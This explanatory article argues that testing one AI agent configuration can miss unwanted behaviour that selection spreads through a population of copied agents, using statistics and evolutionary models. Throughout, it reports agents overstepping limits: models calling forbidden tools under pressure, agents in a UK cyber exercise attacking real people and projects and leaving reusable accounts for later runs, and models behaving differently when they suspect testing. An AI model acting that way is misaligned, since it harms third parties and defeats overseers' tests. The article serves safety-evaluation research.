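# Why testing one AI model's propensities can miss risks that selection creates in a population of agents

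## What does a propensity evaluation measure, and what is it said to miss?

A propensity evaluation measures how often an AI system behaves in some unwanted way when it could do otherwise. A capability evaluation, an older kind of test, measures whether a system can do something at all. Researchers run many propensity evaluations on AI agents, which are language models inside software that lets them read files, call other programs, send messages, keep notes and work through many steps without human intervention. According to an argument borrowed from evolutionary biology, such an evaluation can detect no unwanted behaviour in one agent even though thousands of its copies and modified successors come to show that behaviour.

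### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Suppose an agent manages a small firm's inbox and has permission to delete mail, so it can delete a customer's complaint. How often it would do so when the manager writes "I want this inbox empty by five" is a separate question. The answer could be never, once in two hundred times, or most of the time.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability more precisely, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may therefore know how to explain the making of a bioweapon and still tend to refuse. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a test bed for agents that covertly work against their users, an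 agent that schemes unprompted shows a propensity, while one that schemes only with guidance shows a capability.

A propensity is relative to a range of situations. The inbox agent may delete complaints only on busy days, in which case a tester who tries only quiet days will report a deletion rate of zero.

### How a test runs

The tester writes many scenarios, each with a task that the agent can finish in at least two ways, one acceptable and one not. The agent usually runs through each scenario several times, because a language model samples its output and the same input can lead to different behaviour. A person, a second language model or a program that reads the log then decides which way the agent finished the task. The result is the share of all runs in which the agent behaved unacceptably.

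*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger tests of this kind. It has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an agent copying itself or gathering resources without permission). Each scenario is combined with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, money trouble or the threat of replacement, which makes 5,874 tasks. In every task the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. It is told that both would do the job, which one is forbidden, and what harm the forbidden one would cause. The tools are dummies, so nothing happens when the agent uses them.

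The safe tool, moreover, never works. Each correct call to it returns an error, along with the information that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the call. The agent can keep trying, give up, or reach for the forbidden tool. After at most twelve turns a message arrives that raises the pressure, and there are twelve of these, from senders who climb in rank from automatic notices to board members. With the opening stage that allows up to 156 turns, and the run stops as soon as the agent calls the forbidden tool. No judge has to interpret anything at this point, since the call is there in the log. (Sehwag and colleagues did use a language model afterwards, to sort the reasons that agents gave for their choice.)

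The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent called the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four domains. Across twelve models, the average was 18.6% with no pressure and 46.9% by the end of the pressure messages. Scores under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the testers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings, the average rose to 64.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are more useful here for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

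A score like 46.9% counts any lapse in a long run of turns after the testers have closed the safe route. Because this is a deliberate stress test, the score does not forecast how often agents in ordinary use will do something terrible. Repeating the test with the same set-up gives similar results, and the standard deviation of each model's overall scores never exceeded 1.3 percentage points over three repetitions. But changing the set-up can change the score a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when only the tool's name changed. Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, a plain-language summary of the work, write that the benchmark reveals agents' "true inclinations". That seems too strong, given how much o4-mini's score depended on what the same tool was called.

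Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to single scores of this sort more generally. A score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, they argue, and it can confuse an unwillingness to act with an inability to. They also point out that for many tendencies both too much and too little do harm. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. So they give each question a band of suitable propensity and model the chance of a right answer as

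P(right) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where θ is the model's propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of the band, σ is the logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. From a model's right and wrong answers over some 250 questions one can then work back to the θ that fits best. The same θ can serve on other questions, provided somebody has worked out their bands.

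For the argument about populations, the most useful part of the experiment is its use of system prompts to shift the models' propensities. The experiment tested twelve models under seven system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before any task), ranging from one that pushed hard towards a tendency to one that pushed hard the other way. The measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 pairings of model and tendency. Introversion followed the prompt least closely. The questions were multiple-choice and about mild things, such as a preference for red over blue, and the prompts pushed the models openly. The results therefore show how far a prompt can move a propensity, but not how far the ordinary differences between customers' prompts do.

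### One variant in the test, a population in use

In both experiments, the measured rate changed even though the model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, stayed the same. A test therefore measures a property of the whole combination of weights, prompt, stored memory and scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop). Each such combination is a variant.

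Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain why the scaffold matters so much. A bare model answering a questionnaire gets a short, tidy description and picks from a few options, whereas the same model in a scaffold gets a stream of emails, files and chat in which nobody has marked the relevant fact, and its output turns into actions. They concede that their case against applying results from the bare model to the scaffolded one is preliminary. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds a little evidence from a scaffold that raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum but left another model's unchanged. It recommends that testers report the exact configuration they tested and say which claims about deployment the result supports.

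An agent is rarely deployed in only one configuration. If ten thousand firms adopt the inbox agent, each will write its own instructions, and each agent will build up its own notes. The population is all the agents running or able to run in a deployment, whatever their variant. Its rate of bad behaviour is the average of the variants' rates, weighted by each variant's share of the population. Testing one variant measures that variant's rate, but not the other variants' rates or any variant's share.

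The shares can change, and terms from biology help describe how. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives the example of a coding agent that may copy itself to work on a large job in parallel. Each copy starts with its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them. Agents linked by descent form a lineage. A trait is heritable if it passes from an agent to its copies or successors more often than chance would produce. Traits an agent acquires while working can also be heritable, because its notes are copied along with everything else. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens the inheritance of learned improvements to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. The fitness of a variant is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves in a given environment. A variant can have high fitness because it does good work,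 but also because it costs little to run or hides its mistakes from whoever decides what to copy.

Selection is a change in how common different variants are, caused by some leaving more successors than others. It does not require agents to copy themselves. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. A firm that copies a competitor's prompt because it seems to get results is breeding on a small scale, though the people involved probably don't think of it that way.

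### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place the argument is short.

1. Some rare variant shows the unwanted behaviour, or shows it far more often than the common variants do.
2. The propensity evaluation does not sample that variant.
3. The trait behind the behaviour is heritable.
4. Variants that carry the trait leave more successors than those that do not.
5. Therefore the population's rate rises above the tested rate, although no agent changes its behaviour.

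Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 9,990 of the ten thousand inbox agents each delete a complaint on one busy afternoon in ten thousand. The other ten have picked up a line in their notes saying that anything standing in the way of an empty inbox can be removed, and they delete a complaint on every second busy afternoon. A test of the common variant gives a deletion rate of 0.01%. The population's true rate is already about 0.06%, which is six times as high but still tiny. Managers then notice that a few agents keep unusually tidy inboxes, and they replace their own agents' set-ups with copies of those, including the notes. By the time three thousand of the ten thousand agents have the line, the population's rate is about 15%, but repeating the test on the original variant still gives 0.01%.

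The steps in the argument need different kinds of support. We can calculate the chance that the test missed the variant from the variant's share of the population and the number of draws, though no number of draws would have helped if the variant arose only after the test. The step to the conclusion depends on how the shares change over time, and once they have shifted far enough, it is simple arithmetic. The other three claims are empirical: such variants exist, their trait survives copying, and something in the environment favours them. Whether these claims hold can differ between deployments. For example, a company that starts every agent from the same fixed configuration and wipes its notes each night removes much of the heredity.

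Cadotte, an independent researcher, has published a mathematical model that closely parallels this argument. In the model, selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised reproduction above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. The unwanted behaviour here is itself a way of leaving successors, so its link to fitness is direct. For behaviours such as deleting complaints, lying or breaking security rules, someone has to show why the agents that do these things would multiply. Cadotte acknowledges that his model does not provide evidence of such evolution in a real deployment. That evidence would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. He also calls the timing uncertain.

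*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) reports a simulation in which artificial "models", each a set of beliefs with numerical values, reproduced according to their score on an alignment test. Some beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they scored well on the test but had harmful effects. In one set of runs, the cluster of deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the starting pool, and about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The test did not distinguish deceptive beliefs from benign ones, so selection favoured both over neutral beliefs. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 32% includes beliefs from other clusters that also scored well and had harmful effects, so some of the rise may come from the way beliefs were counted. The simulation involved no language models, but it illustrates how step 4 could happen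 through testing itself, when developers build the next generation from the models that passed.

The empirical steps are disputed. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a short blog post by prior probability, points to Maarten Boudry's July 2026 reply to Müller and his co-authors, which describes evolvable AI in its title as "not yet a Darwinian threat".

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with this one

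People also worry about evaluation awareness, where a model may behave well because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. This concerns a single variant whose rate of misbehaviour differs between the test and use. More realistic tests would help with that, but not with the inbox agents, whose common variant behaves in use exactly as it did in the test. (PropensityBench has a kind of pressure labelled "evaluation awareness", but it varies the level of monitoring described in the messages, not whether the model recognises a benchmark.) The two problems can still reinforce each other. Eicher suggests that if developers keep only the models that score well, they favour models that are good at looking aligned.

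Agents may also do badly together without any selection. For example, one agent might mark messages as urgent whenever another agent has replied to them quickly, while a second replies quickly to whatever is marked urgent. Each is harmless alone, but together they can mark far too many of an office's messages as urgent, even though the mix of variants stays the same. Contagion also needs no copying of agents, because the behaviour spreads between existing agents through messages or shared files. Real cases may combine these effects with selection. Cadotte constructs an example in which two lineages each die out alone but grow without limit together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction, so a tester who examined them separately would have passed both.

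## How rare a behaviour can a test of one model detect?

Suppose a tester runs the common variant of the inbox agent 1,000 times and sees no deleted complaints. That variant's deletion rate could still be well above zero, and the tester can use basic probability to calculate how high it could be.

### What a clean result rules out

Call p the chance that the agent misbehaves in one run, so that the chance of a clean run is 1 − p. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent of each other, then

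P(no events in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of showing a behaviour in each run, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Even a test of 10,000 runs will miss it 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 runs.

In practice the tester does not know p and has to reason backwards from the clean result. The usual convention is to find the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

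p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the 95% upper limit is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with 3,000 deletions in a million tasks. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes three million clean runs. (Extrapolation and reweighted sampling can reach lower rates with fewer runs, but they need further assumptions.)

A rate of zero would also produce 1,000 clean runs, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. The same problem arises in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no patient had during a drug's trials, even though it can make some of them look more frequent than they are. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the drug never causes it.

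*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero harms how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agents. If the judge who reads the logs catches only half of the deletions, the limit doubles to 6/n. And a run that ends after ten minutes gives an agent fewer chances to go wrong than one that lasts all day.

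The limit also depends on whether the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs are ten repeats of each of 100 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines what the agent does. All ten repeats of a scenario then give the same result, so the tester has only 100 independent observations and the limit is 3%. In real tests, the limit is probably between 0.3% and 3%.

### Two populations with the same average

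So far the formula describes one variant. A deployment contains many, and the average rate hides how the misbehaviour is spread among them.

Take two populations, A and B, each with 10,000 equally common variants. In A every variant misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. In B one variant misbehaves every time and the other 9,999 never do. The average rate in both is one in 10,000 runs.

A tester who draws one variant at random and runs it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of catching A. The same test can catch B only if the tester draws the one bad variant, which has a probability of one in 10,000, and running any other variant more times would not help.

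If the tester draws a new variant at random for every run, each run has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong in either population, so 10,000 runs detect the behaviour in A and B with the same probability, 63%. The number of events has the same distribution in both, so the tester cannot use it to tell them apart. A tester with a complete list of variants could run each exactly once, which is certain to catch B's bad variant. But this would produce exactly one event, which also happens in A 37% of the time. To find out which population it is, the tester has to rerun the variant that misbehaved, which will misbehave again in B but almost certainly not in A.

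The difference has a standard mathematical form. Score each run 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it does not, and write pᵢ for the rate of variant i and p̄ for the average rate. The variance of the scores then splits in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the same for A and B. On the right, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation within variants, which comes from chance differences between runs of the same variant. The variance of pᵢ is the variation between variants. All of A's variation is within variants, and all of B's is between them.

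Selection can change a population's rate of misbehaviour only if its variants differ in that rate. Copying a variant from A, however often, leaves the rate at one in 10,000, whereas copying B's bad variant until it makes up 30% of the population raises the rate to 30%. Selection could still affect A, because an agent that misbehaves by chance might record how it did so in notes that its copies inherit, which would create a new variant with a higher rate.

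Most real populations presumably lie between the two. In the invented inbox example, ten of the ten thousand agents deleted a complaint on every second busy afternoon. If a tester has 10,000 runs and draws variants at random, the chance of seeing at least one of those ten delete a complaint depends heavily on how the runs are divided among the variants.

| Variants drawn | Runs of each | Chance of catching a bad variant |
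|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.3% |

Running each variant only once gives the best chance of catching the behaviour, but it leaves the tester unsure what caused it. In this test, the common variants would delete about one complaint and the bad ones about five. The tester can tell them apart with few extra runs by repeating only the half-dozen variants that misbehaved. In five more runs, a bad variant would delete another complaint 97% of the time, and a common one about 0.05% of the time. The design therefore needs both many variants and repeats, but most of the repeats can wait until a variant misbehaves. It also needs a way to draw variants that resemble those in use, which is harder than calculating how many runs to do.

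### 122 runs in July 2026

A small test can detect a common behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to get a protected piece of data out of a simulated network. To measure what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

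Models took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5, which its developer Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, accounted for 43 of the runs. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of them, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

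At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, ten runs would have been enough to catch the behaviour with a probability of about 90%. The clean runs of the other five models are much weaker evidence. They had about nine runs each on average, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few runs, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

Comparing the two models that did misbehave is also risky. Mythos 5 took 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that these are counts, not rates, since AISI did not establish that the conditions matched. Dividing by the number of runs fixes only part of this, because some prompts mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with such a prompt, the agent tried to attack the prohibited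 route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned internet actions. AISI adds that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way with correct instructions.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The binomial formula therefore makes the 21% look more precise than it is.

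The exercise also measured capability and was not designed to look for this behaviour. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and a review of all the runs followed. The 122 runs were enough for the behaviour to occur, but the test's own measurements did not reveal it. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere.

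### How large the follow-up tests were

AISI then built a test for the behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe running 100 simulated scenarios two to five times each per model. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders unconnected to its task, and read the agents' written reasoning to see why some had stopped short of this.

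| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
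| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The lower half of the table is harder to interpret than the upper half. Opus 5.5 had no events in 300 runs, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 1% at best, or 3% if the scenario alone decides the outcome. Mythos 5.1 had one event in 300 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%, so the test can hardly distinguish the two models. GPT-5.5 also had no events, but mostly because its agents ran into obstacles, and its rate might rise in a setting where the attack is easier.

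The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low for a different reason. In 153 of its 200 runs, the agent reached the limit on how much text it can process before it had used all its turns. Drug reviewers raise a similar concern when they ask how long patients were studied.

The newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether better training or this awareness explains the models' low rates. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests training may have contributed. More runs of the same test would not settle the question, because the rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate only in the situations tested.

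A few hundred runs per model can show that a behaviour is common, but not that its rate is much below 1%. If a model ever passed all 5,874 tasks in PropensityBench, the upper limit on its rate of the behaviour would be about 0.05%, which still allows 500 events in a million tasks. The benchmark's tasks also come from only 979 scenarios.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to the design needed for the two populations. They replayed the incident from the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, with simulated tools in place of the internet. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers wrote nine versions of that summary, with 0 to 16 added clarifications that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran each model 25 times with each version, for a total of 225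 runs per model.

Each version of the summary makes a different variant. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who tried only one of these variants would have reported a rate of either 100% or 12%.

### The same behaviour at very different rates

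Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident, starting from one point after the agent's earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is consistent with the 21% from AISI's original runs, because many runs never reach that point.

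The choice of situations can matter far more than the number of runs. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Yet when Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At a rate of 80%, two runs have a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The earlier testing missed it because Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

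Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, from training and many kinds of evaluation, for similar cases. It found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as severe. That is a rate of about one in 69 million. Both this figure and the 80% are rates of harmful action by Anthropic's models, though the seven runs involved four models and most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an attack. Someone who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to expect the 80%.

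The length of a test also limits what it can detect. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A 24-hour review can run many agents in parallel, but it would end before a 34-hour run finished.

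## How does selection make a rare variant common?

How fast a rare variant spreads depends on its relative fitness, which is the average number of successors its carriers leave divided by the average number that other agents leave.

### The odds rule

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one inbox agent in a million has a line in its notes that makes it misbehave in 10% of its tasks, while each of the others misbehaves in one task per million. Suppose also that every successor is an exact copy of its parent.

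Write q for the rare variant's share of the population, w₁ for the average number of successors that a rare agent leaves, and w₀ for the average number that a common agent leaves. The next generation then contains rare and common agents in the ratio q·w₁ to (1 − q)·w₀. If q′ is the rare variant's new share, it follows that

q′/(1 − q′) = r · q/(1 − q), where r = w₁/w₀

The odds of the rare variant, q/(1 − q), are the number of rare agents for each common one. Each generation multiplies these odds by the relative fitness r, so t generations multiply them by rᵗ. The size of the population cancels out, so the rule is the same whether the deployment is growing or shrinking.

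With a relative fitness of 2, the odds double every generation. Twenty doublings multiply them by about 1.05 million, so a variant that started at one in a million makes up more than half the population by generation 20. With a relative fitness of 1.1, it takes about 145 generations to reach that share. The last column of the table gives the chance of observing any misbehaviour in a test of 10,000 runs, if the tester drew a new agent at random for every run.

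| Generation, at fitness 2 | Generation, at fitness 1.1 | Rare variant's share | Average rate of misbehaviour | Chance that the test sees any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 5 | 36 | 0.003% | 0.0004% | 4% |
| 10 | 73 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 64% |
| 15 | 109 | 3% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 145 | 51% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 182 | 97% | 9.7% | over 99.9% |

A test of the starting population has about a 99% chance of detecting no misbehaviour. Even if it did detect some, the odds are ten to one that a common agent was responsible, because the common agents together misbehave ten times as often as the few rare ones. The same test has a good chance of detecting the problem by generation 10 and is almost certain to detect it by generation 15. By then, the average rate of misbehaviour has risen about 3,000-fold, although neither variant has changed its behaviour.

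Relative fitness affects how quickly the variant becomes common far more than its starting share does. At a relative fitness of 2, starting at one in a billion instead of one in a million would add only ten generations, because ten doublings make up a factor of a thousand. A tester who spent a thousand times as much effort to rule out rarer variants would therefore gain ten generations. At a relative fitness of 1.01, a variant starting at one in a million would need nearly 1,400 generations to reach half the population.

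The length of a generation depends on the deployment. If agents copy themselves every hour, 145 generations take six days. If managers replace their agents' set-ups once a week, 145 generations take almost three years, and the firm will probably have changed the underlying model long before then. The rule also holds only if relative fitness stays constant, which is less likely over 145 generations than over 20.

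In a preprint dated November 2026, Cadotte proves the same result for AI agents. In the preprint's example, one variant makes unauthorised copies in 51% of trials and the other in 1%. The riskier variant starts at 10% of the population but has twice the fitness of the other, so the population's average rate passes a certified limit of 11% within two generations.

### The Price equation

The odds rule covers two variants that are copied perfectly. Real deployments have many variants, and a successor may behave differently from its parent. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, also covers these cases. It underlies several topics in evolutionary biology, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that other sciences have also adopted it.

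Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let qᵢ be the share of variant i, wᵢ its fitness, and zᵢ its rate of misbehaviour. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the next generation that descends from variant i, and let zᵢ′ be the average rate of those descendants. It does not matter whether the descendants still belong to variant i, since the label refers to the ancestor. The change in the population's average rate is then

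Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ and regrouping gives

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

By the definition of fitness, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, where w̄ is the average fitness. Substituting this produces the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and misbehaviour, is the part of the change that comes from selection. It is positive if agents that misbehave more than average tend to leave more successors than average, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if they tend to do neither.

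The transmission term, E(wΔz), measures how much more or less successors misbehave than the agents they descend from, on average, with more weight given to parents that have more successors. Frank puts everything other than selection in this term. Suppose each inbox agent rewrites its notes before handing them on, making the instructions a little blunter each time. The average rate of misbehaviour could then rise even if every agent left one successor.

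In the worked example the copying is perfect, so the transmission term is zero. For two variants, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference in fitness times the difference in misbehaviour. In generation 20, with a relative fitness of 2, the covariance is about 0.51 × 0.49 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.025. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.51 gives 0.0165, so the average rate rises from 5.1% to 6.8% in the next generation. At the start, with the same fitness and misbehaviour rates, the average rose by only one in ten million, because q(1 − q) was about one in a million.

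A positive covariance doesn't require the misbehaviour to be useful. Perhaps the notes that contain the line about empty inboxes also contain a good method for finding lost invoices. Managers copy the notes for that method, and the line about empty inboxes is copied too. Deleting complaints would then spread even though the agents gained nothing by it. The argument about populations therefore requires showing only that the unwanted trait occurs together with something that brings successors, which is easier than showing that the trait itself brings them.

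Frank quotes two critics of the Price equation, Nowak and Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology and warn that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. They endorse van Veelen and colleagues' comparison of it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but values it for separating selection from everything else. He also comes close to their practical point by accepting that the equation alone lacks the information needed to follow a population over many generations. A forecast needs further assumptions about how fitness and behaviour change, such as that relative fitness stays constant, as the odds rule assumes.

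### How chance removes a favoured variant

The odds rule allows for fractions of an agent. In a population of a million, however, a share of one in a million is a single agent, and that agent may leave no successors.

In 1922, R. A. Fisher saw that the carriers of a very rare variant can be studied separately from the rest of the population, as *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains. We can then treat each carrier as the start of its own family tree and ask whether that tree dies out.

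Suppose the total population stays the same size and the number of successors per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. A carrier of the favoured variant then has r successors on average. Call π the chance that its line survives for good. Each successor also has a chance π of founding a line that survives, so the number of successors who do so is Poisson with mean rπ. The original line dies out if that number is zero, which gives

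1 − π = e^(−rπ)

*Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* gives a version of this equation that allows for imperfect copying. With perfect copying, the variant's chance of surviving is about 18% for a relative fitness of 1.1 and about 80% for a relative fitness of 2. So in the worked example with a single carrier, the variant with the smaller advantage would disappear more than four times out of five. The figure of 145 generations applies only when the variant survives, and only roughly, because surviving lines have usually had some early luck and spread faster than the formula predicts.

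Much of the risk of losing a rare variant comes in the first generation. A carrier has a 33% chance of leaving no successors if its relative fitness is 1.1, and a 14% chance if it is 2. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* describes the early generations as a hurdle, after which selection can spread a favoured variant through the whole population.

Survival also depends on how unevenly agents reproduce. For a small advantage s = r − 1, a rule of thumb known as Haldane's formula puts the chance of survival at about 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of successors, according to *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*. With Poisson numbers the variance is about 1, and an advantage of 0.1 gives 20%, close to the exact 18%. Now suppose that most managers copy one or two admired set-ups and ignore the rest. The variance might then be 10, and the chance of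 survival would fall to about 2%. (The formula is no use for large advantages. At a relative fitness of 2 and a variance of 1 it gives a probability of 200%.)

A rare variant is less likely to die out by chance in a larger population. If one in a million agents carries it, a population of ten million has ten carriers, and the chance that at least one of their lines survives is 86% even at a relative fitness of 1.1. With a hundred carriers, the chance is nearly 100%.

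### Why losing one carrier may not matter

A variant that has arisen once can arise again, and population geneticists build this into their simulations. In one set of runs in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, favourable mutations arrive at a rate equal to the population size times the mutation rate. If one is lost by chance, the population is unchanged and the simulation moves on to the next mutation.

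To apply the same arithmetic to agents, suppose there are a million inbox agents and each new copy has a one in ten million chance of picking up the bad line spontaneously. A new carrier then appears once every ten generations on average. At a relative fitness of 1.1, an average of between five and six carriers must appear before one starts a lineage that survives, which takes about 57 generations. At a relative fitness of 2, the wait is about 12 or 13 generations. The variant then needs another 145 generations to spread at a fitness of 1.1, or 20 at a fitness of 2.

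When a variant keeps arising, a low chance of survival for each occurrence only delays its spread. A firm that finds and deletes one bad agent has not removed the cause, so the variant can arise again. Agents that run on the same weights and do similar work may well write similar notes, so the line could appear much more often than in this example. Finding the true rate would require observing agents, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

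### Copying errors and costs

So far every successor of a rare agent has inherited the line. If only a fraction f of them inherit it, each carrier leaves f times as many carriers, so the variant's share grows by a factor of about r·f per generation instead of r while the variant is rare.

With a relative fitness of 1.1, the variant grows by a factor of 1.045 if fidelity is 95%, but at 90% the factor is 0.99 and the variant shrinks towards zero, even though its carriers still leave more successors than other agents do. To grow, the variant needs a fidelity above 1 divided by its relative fitness, which is about 91% here. A variant with a relative fitness of 2 needs only a fidelity above 50%.

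Copying errors also limit how common the variant can become. If agents that lose the line turn back into common agents, the share settles at

q* = (rf − 1)/(r − 1)

At a relative fitness of 1.1 and 95% fidelity, the variant's share of the population settles at 45%, and the average rate of misbehaviour levels off at 4.5%. The share takes almost 300 generations to get halfway to 45%. At a relative fitness of 2 with the same fidelity, the share settles at 90%.

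The two terms of the Price equation cancel at this point. In the 45% case, selection adds about 0.24 percentage points to the average rate each generation, and copying errors remove the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier paper in the same series as Frank's, describes this as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay.

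Misbehaviour may also leave an agent with fewer successors. If a manager notices that complaints are missing and replaces the agent, other agents will not copy it. Suppose the line would give its carriers a relative fitness of 1.1 if nobody noticed the deletions. If managers remove more than about 9% of the carriers before other agents copy them, the relative fitness falls below 1 and the odds shrink each generation. At a relative fitness of 0.9, a variant carried by half the population would fall to about 1% after 44 generations.

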